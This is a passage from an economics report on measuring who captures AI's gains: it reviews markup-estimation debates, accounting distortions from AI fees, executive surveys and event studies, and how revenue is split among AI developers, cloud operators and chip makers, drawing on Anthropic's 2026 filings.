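De Loecker and colleagues applied the formula to US listed companies from 1955 to 2016. For the variable input they used cost of goods sold, the accounting line for the direct costs of what a firm sells. The average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median firm's markup did not change, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two thirds of the increase came from sales moving towards firms that already had high markups.

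If those estimates are right, a few large firms already had enough pricing power before generative AI to keep much of any cost saving. Critics have disputed the estimates on several grounds.

The economist James Traina objected in 2018 that firms had been shifting their spending from direct costs to overhead, such as head-office salaries and advertising, and he found a smaller rise in markups after allowing for that. Susanto Basu questioned whether markups this high are plausible, and a rough calculation shows why. A firm's average cost divided by its marginal cost equals its markup multiplied by (1 − its profit rate). De Loecker and colleagues put the average profit rate, after overhead and the cost of capital, at about 1 percent of sales in 1980 and 8 percent in 2016. For a firm with the average markup and profit rate, average cost would have been 20 percent above marginal cost in 1980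 and 48 percent above it in 2016, which is a very large change in how firms produce things.

De Loecker and colleagues accept that overhead grew from 15 to 21 percent of total cost, but reply that markups grew by more than firms needed to cover it. They note that the profit rate rose and that firms with the highest overhead also made the highest profits. The profit rate is a better measure of capture than the markup because it counts all costs. It rose by 7 percentage points, while the markup rose by 40.

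A second objection is that company accounts record revenue, not the number of units sold, so researchers may estimate the elasticity of revenue in place of the elasticity of output. *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) shows that this substitution gives an estimated markup of 1, whatever the true markup is. A firm with pricing power has to cut its price to sell more, so 1 percent more input raises its revenue by a smaller percentage than its output. At the most profitable price, the revenue elasticity is θ/μ. The formula above implies that the input's share of revenue is also θ/μ, so dividing the elasticity by the share gives 1.

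Bond and colleagues conclude that markup estimates made without data on quantities may contain nothing useful about trends or differences between firms. De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2026), in *The hitchhiker's guide to markup estimation*, argue from their own analytical framework that financial data can still measure both. De Loecker and colleagues partly answer the criticism by fixing the elasticity at 0.85 in every year, which leaves the path of the markup much the same. The rise therefore comes from direct costs shrinking as a share of revenue, which is visible in firms' accounts, but why they shrank remains an open question.

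The most damaging criticism is about the data. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, a comment with the same main title as the original, found that the code behind the 2020 results dropped 27 percent of observations, mostly because those firms did not report overhead separately. The published article did not mention this. With those observations restored, the average markup still reaches a similar level in 2016, but almost all of the rise comes from finance and insurance. Without that sector, the average rises from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

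The rise in finance is largely an accounting artifact. The database counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually leaves its interest payments out of cost of goods sold. On that basis the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 267 percent in 2011 and 2,130 percent in 2016.

De Loecker and colleagues replied that outliers among drug makers drive the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got nearly the same answer. De Loecker and Eeckhout maintain in a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, that markups have risen in the United States and around the world. Both sets of results show that sales have moved towards firms with high markups and that the highest markups have risen. The claim of a rise across the whole economy is much weaker than it looked in 2020.

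### How an AI subscription can distort the markup

The arguments about overhead and accounting are especially strong for AI. Suppose a firm with revenue of $100 replaces support staff who cost $5 with an AI subscription that costs $5. Its accountants recorded the staff as a direct cost, but they record the subscription as overhead, along with the firm's other software.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
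| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Direct costs | $70 | $65 |
| Overhead | $20 | $25 |
| Capital costs and profit | $10 | $10 |
| Measured markup (θ = 0.85) | 1.21 | 1.31 |

The firm's price, total costs and profit stay the same, yet its measured markup rises by almost a quarter of the increase that De Loecker and colleagues found over 36 years. An analyst who took the markup as a sign of capture would conclude that the firm had kept a large gain from AI, even though there was no gain.

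The contract determines whether the new figure is wrong or only misleading. If the supplier charges for each request, serving another customer still costs the firm money, and the true markup has not changed. If the subscription is a flat fee, another customer costs less to serve, so the markup over marginal cost has risen, but the firm needs the higher markup to pay the fee.

Re-estimating the elasticity could correct the error, since an elasticity of 0.79 would bring the measured markup back to 1.21. But the correction would come late because, as Benkard and colleagues document, the original study estimated one elasticity for each broad sector, from five years of data at a time. A firm that adopts AI before the rest of its sector would get an elasticity that mostly reflects firms without it.

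The same problem affects firms that do gain. If the call centre from the first section books its $0.2 million AI fee as overhead, its revenue divided by its direct costs rises by 13.5 percent. If it books the fee as a direct cost, the ratio rises by 7.4 percent, so bookkeeping would account for nearly half of the larger increase. The error can also lower the ratio. A software company that replaces sales staff, an overhead cost, with AI that it books as a cost of serving customers will seem to have lost pricing power.

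US accounting rules let firms decide how to divide up their operating expenses, and Benkard and colleagues note that large companies such as Ford and UPS have not consistently reported overhead as a separate item. An analyst using markups should therefore find where the firm has recorded the AI fee, move the part that varies with use into variable costs, and check whether the profit rate also rose, which it did not in the table above.

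### What executives report

Company accounts show profit but not what caused it. A firm that adopted AI in 2025 may also have raised prices, closed an office and gained from a fall in energy costs. Researchers have therefore asked executives to estimate AI's contribution to profit.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. Subscriptions, services and training, rather than hardware or software built in-house, accounted for 65 percent of AI spending at small firms and 54 percent at those with 500 or more employees. Firms normally treat such spending as an operating expense, so the bookkeeping problem could be common.

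The survey measured productivity in two ways. The executives estimated how much AI had changed output per worker. They also estimated separately how much it had changed revenue and employment, and the researchers took the difference:

implied productivity growth = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

with both effects in percent. On this measure AI raised productivity by 0.6 percent in 2025, and the executives' forecasts implied 1.8 percent for 2026. Their direct estimates were much higher. The March 2026 version by Baslandze and colleagues put them at 1.8 percent for 2025 and 3.0 percent for 2026.

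Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to delay. Firms spend time learning and reorganizing before sales respond, and revenue may not yet reflect better quality. In all four broad sectors, the gains that executives reported for 2025 were close to those that their revenue and employment forecasts implied for 2026, which fits a lag of about a year. But the 2026 figures rest on forecasts by the same executives, so excessive optimism could also explain the match.

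Part of the gap could also arise because customers or staff capture some of the gain. If AI lets each worker serve 1.8 percent more customers and the firm cuts its prices by 1.2 percent, revenue per worker rises by only 0.6 percent, and customers receive the rest. Saved time that staff take as leisure could have a similar effect, if executives count faster work as higher output. The survey cannot separate these explanations from a delay, but the distinction matters because the firm will eventually receive a delayed gain and will never receive one that went to customers or staff.

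Implied productivity growth does not measure profit. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15 percent of it. The rest combines real efficiency gains with changes in purchases and markups, so a firm that used AI only to charge more would appear more productive. The gains were largest at firms that aimed to use AI to develop products or reach customers, and were not reliably linked to the aim of cutting labor costs. Some of the revenue behind these gains may also have come at competitors' expense.

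AI fees seem to take only a small share of the gains. A firm with the median revenue in the March version, $46 million, and the median AI budget for 2026, $35,000, would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on AI. The figure based on averages, which very large companies dominate, is about 0.24 percent. Both are small beside an expected 1.8 percent rise in revenue per worker, although the budgets may omit the staff time needed to make the tools work.

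A larger survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average effect was 0.29 percent. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. US executives expected the largest productivity gain, about 2.3 percent.

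The averages in both surveys are approximate because executives chose from ranges, which the researchers converted to numbers. Yotzov and colleagues, for example, counted every gain below 5 percent as 2.5 percent. Most executives also knew their firms' sales and payrolls far better than they could know what those would have been without AI. However, both groups of researchers found that the executives they survey have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales.

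The forecasts can give an upper limit on what firms expect to keep. Take a firm that pays its staff $60 of every $100 of value added. If output rises by 0.8 percent, employment falls by 0.7 percent, and pay and prices stay the same, the amount left for profit, capital costs and AI fees rises from $40 to about $41.20. The firm would keep the whole gain except for the fee. Prices are unlikely to stay the same for long, because most of the firm's rivals are using AI too.

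### What share prices measure

A company's market value should reflect investors' expectations about wages, prices, AI fees and competition. In that sense, it measures the owners' share of a gain more closely than any markup does.

Economists isolate the effect of a piece of news with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract the normal movement from the actual one:

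abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Researchers estimate the constants a and b from a period before the news. If a company's shares usually rise 1.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in the market, and they rise 4 percent while the market rises 2 percent, the abnormal return is 1.6 percent. The researchers add up the abnormal returns over a short window around the event, which leaves little time for other news to affect the share price.

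The economists Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang studied the release of ChatGPT by comparing companies whose workforces were more or less exposed to AI. According to Yotzov and colleagues, companies with highly exposed workforces gained 5 percent in value relative to others within two weeks of the release.

No company could have earned much from ChatGPT in two weeks. The jump measures a change in the profit that investors expect, and a company's value adds up expected profits over many years, with later ones discounted:

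value = π₁/(1 + r) + π₂/(1 + r)² + π₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here π₁ is expected profit in the first year and r is the yearly return that investors require. For a company worth $100 billion, a 5 percent jump in the share price adds $5 billion to its value. With r at 8 percent, that could reflect extra profit of $0.4 billion a year forever, or of $1.4 billion in the first year, shrinking by 20 percent a year to less than $0.2 billion in the tenth. The share price is the same in both cases, so an economist who assumed the first when the second was true would greatly overestimate the owners' long-run share.

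Investors may also expect profit from sources other than productivity. If they think AI will weaken employees' bargaining power, shares in companies with exposed workforces will rise even if nobody produces more. The 5 percent is also a relative difference, so it could mean that the exposed companies gained 5 percent or that the others lost about as much. Babina (2026) warns in her research review, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, that data on investors' perceptions and data on what firms do with AI can lead to different conclusions. Estimating capture from a price jump requires checking years later whether the profits arrived.

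### Firms that invested early

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied US listed companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, when AI mostly meant machine-learning systems that made predictions from a company's data. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on AI, so the researchers estimated it from the number of employees with AI skills. They identified the skills that appear alongside machine learning in 180 million job advertisements, then searched hundreds of millions of résumés for employees who had them.

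A company whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than average increased its sales by 19.5 percent, its employment by 18.1 percent and its market value by 22.3 percent over the eight years. Its growth sped up only two or three years after it invested, which counts against the possibility that fast-growing companies simply bought more AI. Babina and colleagues also looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that turned out to be strong in AI. Those companies could hire AI graduates more easily, for reasons unrelated to their own prospects, and they also grew faster.

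The companies' costs rose about as fast as their sales. Sales per worker and markups did not change. So AI made these companies larger, mostly through new products, without letting them keep more of each dollar of sales. Their owners gained because the companies earned a normal margin on more sales.

The growth was much stronger at companies that were already large, perhaps because they had more data to train systems on. In industries that invested more in AI, the largest company's share of sales rose by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. Total sales in those industries also rose, so the largest companies were not only taking sales from competitors. AI can concentrate profit in fewer firms even when no firm's margin changes, so an analyst who looked only at margins would miss this effect.

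These results predate generative AI, and a large company's advantage may be smaller now that a ten-person firm can rent the same model. Later work has changed the finding on productivity. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) found that firms that invested more in AI had faster productivity growth in recent years, though not over the previous decade. Babina puts the difference at roughly one percentage point a year from 2018 to 2024 for a one-standard-deviation increase in investment, and the difference builds up over several years. Company accounts record revenue, so part of it could reflect higher prices.

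*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell significantly at first after firms installed AI and rose only later. Researchers who looked only at the first year or two could conclude that the owners had lost money when they were investing in a later gain. The average for the firms that later grew also leaves out firms that did not survive the early losses.

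### How rivals erode the early profit

The first firm to use a new tool usually earns more from it before its competitors have it than after. In the five-firm market from the section on consumers, AI cuts the cost of a unit from $20 to $10. Suppose for now that the AI itself is free.

| Who has the AI | Price | First adopter's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm | $33.33 | $178 | $178 |
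| One firm | $31.67 | $469 | $136 |
| All five firms | $25.00 | $225 | $225 |

The first adopter gains $292. After its rivals catch up, it keeps only $47 of that, and customers receive most of the rest through the lower price.

The table also shows the size of the spillover that distorts comparisons between firms. While only one firm has the AI, it earns $333 more than each rival, so a difference-in-differences study would estimate its gain at $333. That overstates the gain by $42, which is what each rival lost. Even the correct figure of $292 is more than the total gain to owners and customers across the economy, about $238, because the first adopter took the difference from its competitors. Event studies that compare exposed companies with others have the same weakness.

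How quickly the early profit disappears depends on what rivals can copy. They can buy an AI subscription within a day, but copying what a firm has built around it takes longer. Babina, He and Jiang trace the recent productivity gains to what they call organization capital, the durable knowledge a firm builds into its systems, data and ways of working. For example, a competitor cannot buy the scheduling system that a hospital chain has spent three years rebuilding around AI. The spending lowers the chain's reported profit while it builds the system and raises it afterwards.

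The example so far leaves out the price of the AI. Suppose four of the five firms have it and the last one is deciding whether to buy. That firm would earn $44 without the AI and $225 before the fee with it, so it would pay up to $181. If the supplier charges each firm $100, all five will buy, and each will end up with $125, which is $53 less than it earned before the AI existed. Productivity has risen and every firm has made a sensible decision, but the deploying firms' share of the gain is negative.

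## Measuring what AI developers and compute owners receive

The AI supplier in that five-firm market collects $500, but a real AI developer would pay part of it to a cloud operator for computing power. The cloud operator would have bought chips from a company such as Nvidia, which pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. An analyst measuring the suppliers' share has to count each dollar only once across these companies, and then separate rent from the income each company needs to stay in business.

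### Following a dollar through the supply chain

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an application that reviews documents. The table uses illustrative shares to show who receives the money. The model developer spends half of its revenue on computing, close to the share that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent in spring 2026.

| Company | Takes in | Pays to the next company | Keeps |
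|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI developer | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud operator | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $15 | $4 | $11 |
| Chip manufacturer | $4 | – | $4 |
| Total | $209 | $109 | $100 |

Adding up the companies' revenues gives a total of $209 for $100 of spending. Subtracting what each company pays to the next removes the double counting. The amounts in the last column still aren't profit, because each company has to pay its staff, electricity bill and lenders out of them.

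Resale makes the subtraction harder. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers, and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer may record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, or only $80 of revenue, depending on which company the accountants treat as the seller. Anthropic does not disclose what it earns through each cloud company or what it pays them, so outsiders cannot correct for this difference.

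Timing is a bigger problem, because cloud operators buy chips years before customers have paid for their use. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centers, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its data-center sales were more than six times Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue. If the hardware lasts five years, AI customers need to pay only about $5.4 billion per quarter to cover those purchases, plus the cost of earlier ones.

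Nvidia's revenue so far has come mostly from cloud companies' shareholders and lenders, who expect AI customers to pay them back. If customers never spend enough, part of Nvidia's profit will have been a transfer from those investors rather than a share of a productivity gain.

### What Anthropic's accounts contain

The best evidence on an AI developer's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 before selling shares to the public. An amendment, *S-1/A-1*, added third-quarter results on November 2. Auditors have checked the annual figures but not those for 2026.

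EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that expense with first-half revenue of $16.286 billion. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives separate figures for the second quarter, and 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives figures for the third. Subtracting the second quarter from the first half gives the first quarter.

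| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72 cents | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48 cents | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58 cents | −0.6 |

Anthropic reports the inverse ratio, revenue divided by compute cost, as "compute efficiency". It was 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025, so the company spent about $1.45 on compute for each dollar of revenue. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) puts the ratio at about 0.40 in early 2025, or $2.50 of compute per dollar of revenue. Compute cost includes training new models as well as answering customers' requests.

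The split can change quickly from one quarter to the next. Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute cost by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Between the second and third quarters, the figure was 80 cents. Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded the contracted capacity, it bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing's statement that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. An estimate of the developer's share based on a single quarter could be badly wrong in either direction.

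Two other figures in the accounts are easy to misread. The third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months comes from convertible notes, loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed the lenders became worth more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. The lenders gained the same amount, and the productivity gain from AI did not change.

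OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so estimates of its share rest on press reports and on what investors will pay. 吕 cites market reports that OpenAI cut the target valuation for its next funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At the 8 percent return used earlier for share prices, that is what $120 billion of profit a year forever would be worth. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Buyers of the shares therefore expect Anthropic to capture far more than it does now, and they could be wrong.

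### Why totals for compute commitments differ

Anthropic has also promised to buy a lot of computing power. Published totals include those in *Meet the father of Claude*, a note by the investment firm InterCapital; Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026); Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026); and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The largest of these is six times the smallest, mainly because they count different contracts.

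| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $145 billion | Three agreements, with Amazon, Google and SpaceX | InterCapital |
| At least $269 billion | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Rijo, October |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from all major partners | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven service and equipment-lease contracts | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing plus chip leases | Kahn |
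| About $800 billion | Compute commitments in the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 | Rijo, November |

Even the most complete total, $895.4 billion, is a poor measure of what compute owners will receive. According to 吕, about $69.8 billion of it falls due in the year to September 2027, and about half by the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a partner obtaining finance, or can be cancelled before the arrangement takes effect. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX could be worth $45 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is firm at any time.

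Commitments are also future costs, so adding them to the suppliers' current revenue would mix several years. They do show how much Anthropic's customers would have to spend for its revenue to cover them. The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little notice.

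The type of contract will also affect future comparisons. Anthropic used to buy computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now also leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat these leases more like investments and spread the cost over time. If they treat part of each lease payment as interest, that part drops out of operating costs, and the operating margin improves even though Anthropic pays the same amount. To be comparable from 2025 to 2027, the compute ratio needs to include the full cost of the leased machines in every year.

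### Gross margin and rent

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on what Kahn describes as serving tokens to customers. A token is a small piece of text or other data, and developers charge for most usage by the token. That cost leaves a gross margin of 85 percent, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The margin shrinks quickly when more costs are included.

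| First half of 2026 | Left over ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| After the cost of serving customers | 13.9 | 85% |
| After all compute, including training | 7.3 | 45% |
| After all operating costs | −0.7 | −4% |

Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research computing in the same half-year. That is more than Anthropic's total compute expense, so the figure probably includes researchers' pay.

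The 85 percent is close to the short-run rent on models that already exist. The long-run rent is what remains after research and training costs as well. For a model that sells for two years, it is

rent = m₁/(1 + r) + m₂/(1 + r)² − T

where m₁ and m₂ are revenue less serving costs in each year, T is the cost of research and training, and r is the return that investors require. Suppose T is $6 billion, m₁ is $4 billion and m₂ is $3 billion, all with an 85 percent gross margin. If investors require 10 percent, the rent is about $0.1 billion. If they require 15 percent because a rival might release a better model, the rent is −$0.25 billion. In either case an 85 percent gross margin goes with almost no rent.

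Operating profit can also understate rent, because accounts record staff pay as a cost even when part of it is rent. Anthropic spent about $8 billion on things other than compute in the first half, including pay and shares for its staff. If a researcher earns several times what any employer outside AI would offer, the excess is rent. It belongs in the workers' share of the gain, although very few workers receive it.

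A cloud operator's return depends on how long its hardware stays useful. Suppose an operator spends $100 on chips that bring in $27 a year after electricity and other running costs. If the chips earn that for six years, the return is about 16 percent a year, part of which is rent. If newer chips make them worthless after four years, the return is about 3 percent a year, less than the operator could have earned elsewhere. The operator's first-year accounts can look the same in both cases.

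Nvidia's net income was 56 percent of its revenue. Net income is what remains after research, other operating costs and tax, so it probably contains much more rent than a gross margin of the same size would. Some of it still compensates Nvidia for the risk that its designs would fail, and one exceptional quarter is a poor guide to a chip maker's average over good and bad years.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

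Amazon, Google and Microsoft finance Anthropic, resell its models and sell it computing power. InterCapital notes that Amazon committed to invest a further $25 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic pledged to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business.

Such deals can inflate both companies' figures. Suppose a cloud operator buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, and the developer spends the money on the operator's computing. The operator's revenue rises by $10 billion, and if providing the computing costs it $4 billion, its operating profit rises by $6 billion. The developer looks like a major buyer of compute. If the new investment raises the developer's valuation, the operator may also record a gain on shares it already held. But no outside customer has paid anything. The two companies have used up $4 billion of real resources, and the operator holds new shares whose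 value depends on the developer attracting customers.

To correct for this, an analyst can treat the two companies as one and count only money from outside. For Anthropic, the correction was large in 2025 and is smaller now. In the last quarter of 2025, revenue covered only 69 percent of compute costs, so investors must have paid the rest. In the first half of 2026, customers were paying the computing bill. Anthropic's operations produced $3.93 billion in cash, according to Tully, and Mowshowitz estimates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Investors' money may matter more again if revenue does not keep up with the commitments.

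Because of cross-ownership, splitting the gains by supply-chain layer also gives a different result from splitting them by owner. Anthropic's strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of its shares that has no ordinary votes but the same claim on profits as other shares. If Anthropic's profits grow, some of the gains that the accounts show as going to the developer will belong to compute owners.

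### Which layer gains most

Nishball, Patel and Cheang of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, make the best-known case that profit has moved to AI developers in *AI Value Capture* (May 2026). They say suppliers of hardware and power captured the value from 2023 to 2025, until AI agents became useful enough that businesses would pay far more for them. By their figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to more than $44 billion by May, while its gross margin on serving customers rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent. The May revenue figure is consistent with the $11.6 billion that Anthropic later reported for the second quarter.

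Part of the argument is that Nvidia and TSMC have not raised prices in step with the value of what their chips produce. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a data-center system from Nvidia's new Rubin generation costs $38.1 per watt, compared with $37.4 for the previous generation, but delivers more than twice the performance per watt. A buyer therefore gets the same performance for about half the money, and the saving goes to cloud operators, developers or their customers.

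Some argue that competition will not erase AI developers' profits, for two reasons. Customers will pay more for the best model, even when cheaper ones score nearly as well on benchmarks. And because compute is scarce, no developer can serve the whole market, so developers have little reason to undercut each other.

Chip and memory profits are the main evidence against the claim by Nishball and colleagues that AI developers are "capturing all the value now". In its best quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of 8 cents on each dollar of revenue. Nvidia made 56 cents per dollar after tax, and its profit for the quarter was nearly four times Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue. SemiAnalysis itself reported that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May, and that the price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, on a one-year contract rose 40 percent from its low in October 2025.

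The two sides partly measure different things. SemiAnalysis tracks changes in developers' margin on serving customers, while Nvidia's accounts show its profit after nearly all costs. A developer's margin can improve quickly while the chip maker still earns far more. Capture depends on the money each company keeps after all its costs, and by that measure hardware companies were well ahead in 2026.

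Anthropic's third quarter also shows a weakness in the scarcity argument. Compute was scarce, as Nishball and colleagues predicted, but the scarcity raised Anthropic's costs as well as protecting its prices. If the short-term compute cost twice as much as capacity under long contracts, $2.5 billion of the $5 billion was a premium paid to compute owners, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion instead of a loss.

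### Cheaper tokens, open-weight models and scarce chips

A falling token price can mean developers are passing on lower costs, competition is cutting into their margins, or both. In November 2025 Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of its predecessors. Nishball and colleagues think its margin on Opus rose anyway, because better software and newer chips cut the cost per token even more than the price fell. They also found that the average price Anthropic received per token rose, as customers moved from a cheaper model to Opus.

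List prices can be misleading for another reason. Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but an agent reads about 300 tokens for each one it writes, and it rereads most of them from a cache at $0.50 per million. If 91 percent of the input comes from the cache, the average price is

(273 × $0.50 + 27 × $5 + 1 × $25) / 301 = $0.99 per million tokens

which matches the SemiAnalysis estimate for agents' work. A price index based on list prices would miss a change in how much of the input comes from the cache, and that could matter more to customers than a price cut.

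Price cuts from new model versions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 3 percent of what third-quarter revenue would have been without the cuts. The savings went to buyers, mostly businesses. Compute owners can still benefit from cheaper tokens, because customers use more of them and each one needs computing power.

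Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. This limits what other developers can charge. The last of the five firms in the earlier example would pay up to $181 for AI, but if an open-weight model that costs $20 to run gave it the same saving, no supplier could charge it more than $20. If the open model gave a smaller saving, the developer of a better model could charge up to $20 plus the difference. In May, Nishball and colleagues thought the gap in quality was still so wide that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model priced at less than a fifth of Opus, did little to hold down Opus prices. If the gap narrows, buyers will gain at the expense of AI developers, while compute owners will lose little, since open-weight models run on the same chips.

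When chips are scarce, companies benefit if they hold capacity that others need and can raise its price. This favours memory makers, which have raised prices, over Nvidia, which had hardly done so by May, according to SemiAnalysis's estimate. It also favours cloud operators selling short-term capacity, and developers that signed long contracts before prices rose. Nvidia does charge some customers more than others. A small cloud company may pay about twice as much for networking equipment as Amazon or Microsoft would, which adds around 10 percent to the cost of a complete system.

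Scarcity also keeps older chips profitable. SemiAnalysis estimates that the best configuration of a newer Nvidia chip, the GB300, processes about 17 times as many tokens as the best configuration of an H100 at a total cost 70 percent higher, so each token costs about a tenth as much to produce. Operators can rent out H100s at rising prices only while newer chips are scarce. Once there are enough, rents on the old chips will fall sharply, and developers with spare capacity will have more reason to compete on price.

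### Estimating who owns the chips

If scarce chips earn rent, working out who receives it requires knowing who owns the chips. Companies rarely disclose this, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates ownership by combining several incomplete sources.

One estimate of who buys AI chips starts with the total number sold, which it infers from chip makers' revenue, reported prices and some direct disclosures of volumes. It then divides Nvidia's sales, which make up most of the total, among buyers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers account for roughly half of its data-center revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated how much each one buys. Bloomberg put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centers made up about 88 percent of that revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data-center revenue was about 21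 percent.

Epoch AI checks these shares against the companies' own capital spending. Meta's share was about 11 percent in 2024. If it had stayed there, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than before, which is implausible during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its 2025 estimate to about 13 percent. It estimates Microsoft's share at 21 percent, Amazon's and Google's at about 9 percent each, and Oracle's at 7 to 8 percent. It also adjusts for the lower prices that very large customers pay, then runs a simulation that draws each uncertain number at random many times to produce a range instead of a single figure.

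Epoch AI uses different methods for other buyers. It estimates the chip holdings of xAI, now part of SpaceX, from the operating capacity of xAI's data centers. For China, it uses Nvidia's revenue from chips made for the Chinese market and doesn't separately model the number of smuggled chips. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies. Everything it can't assign goes into a large "Other" category, so a rise in that category could come from many small owners or one big new one.

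Ownership is still some way from capture. The yearly rent on a chip is

rent per chip = rental price − running cost − loss of value − required return on the chip's value

and an owner with many chips on cheap long contracts may earn less than one with a few to rent out at short notice. The owner may also pass some of the benefit to its own business, as when Google uses its chips to run its own AI products. Leases blur the picture further. Broadcom's machines may sit on Anthropic's balance sheet and in a partner's data center at the same time, and anyone updating an ownership estimate has to decide whose they are.

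### What supplier revenue reveals about the gain

Suppliers' revenue gives a minimum for the benefit buyers expect from AI, but it doesn't show the size of the actual productivity gain. A firm that pays $100,000 a year for AI presumably expects at least $100,000 of benefit before subtracting the fee, and the same reasoning applies to all buyers' payments combined. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's customers expect at least $68 billion a year of benefit from using Claude.

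The floor depends on buyers' expectations, which may be wrong. Some firms are still experimenting, and many executives in the surveys described earlier could not yet see any effect on sales per employee. The floor also applies only to each buyer separately. When firms buy AI to keep up with their rivals, supplier revenue can exceed the gain to the economy even if every buyer judges its own interest correctly. In the five-firm market, AI raises the combined gain of firms and customers by about $826, and each firm would pay up to about $181 for AI if its rivals already had it. A supplier that charged all five firms that much would collect about $903, more than the whole gain, because part of what each firm pays for is keeping business it would otherwise lose to the other four.

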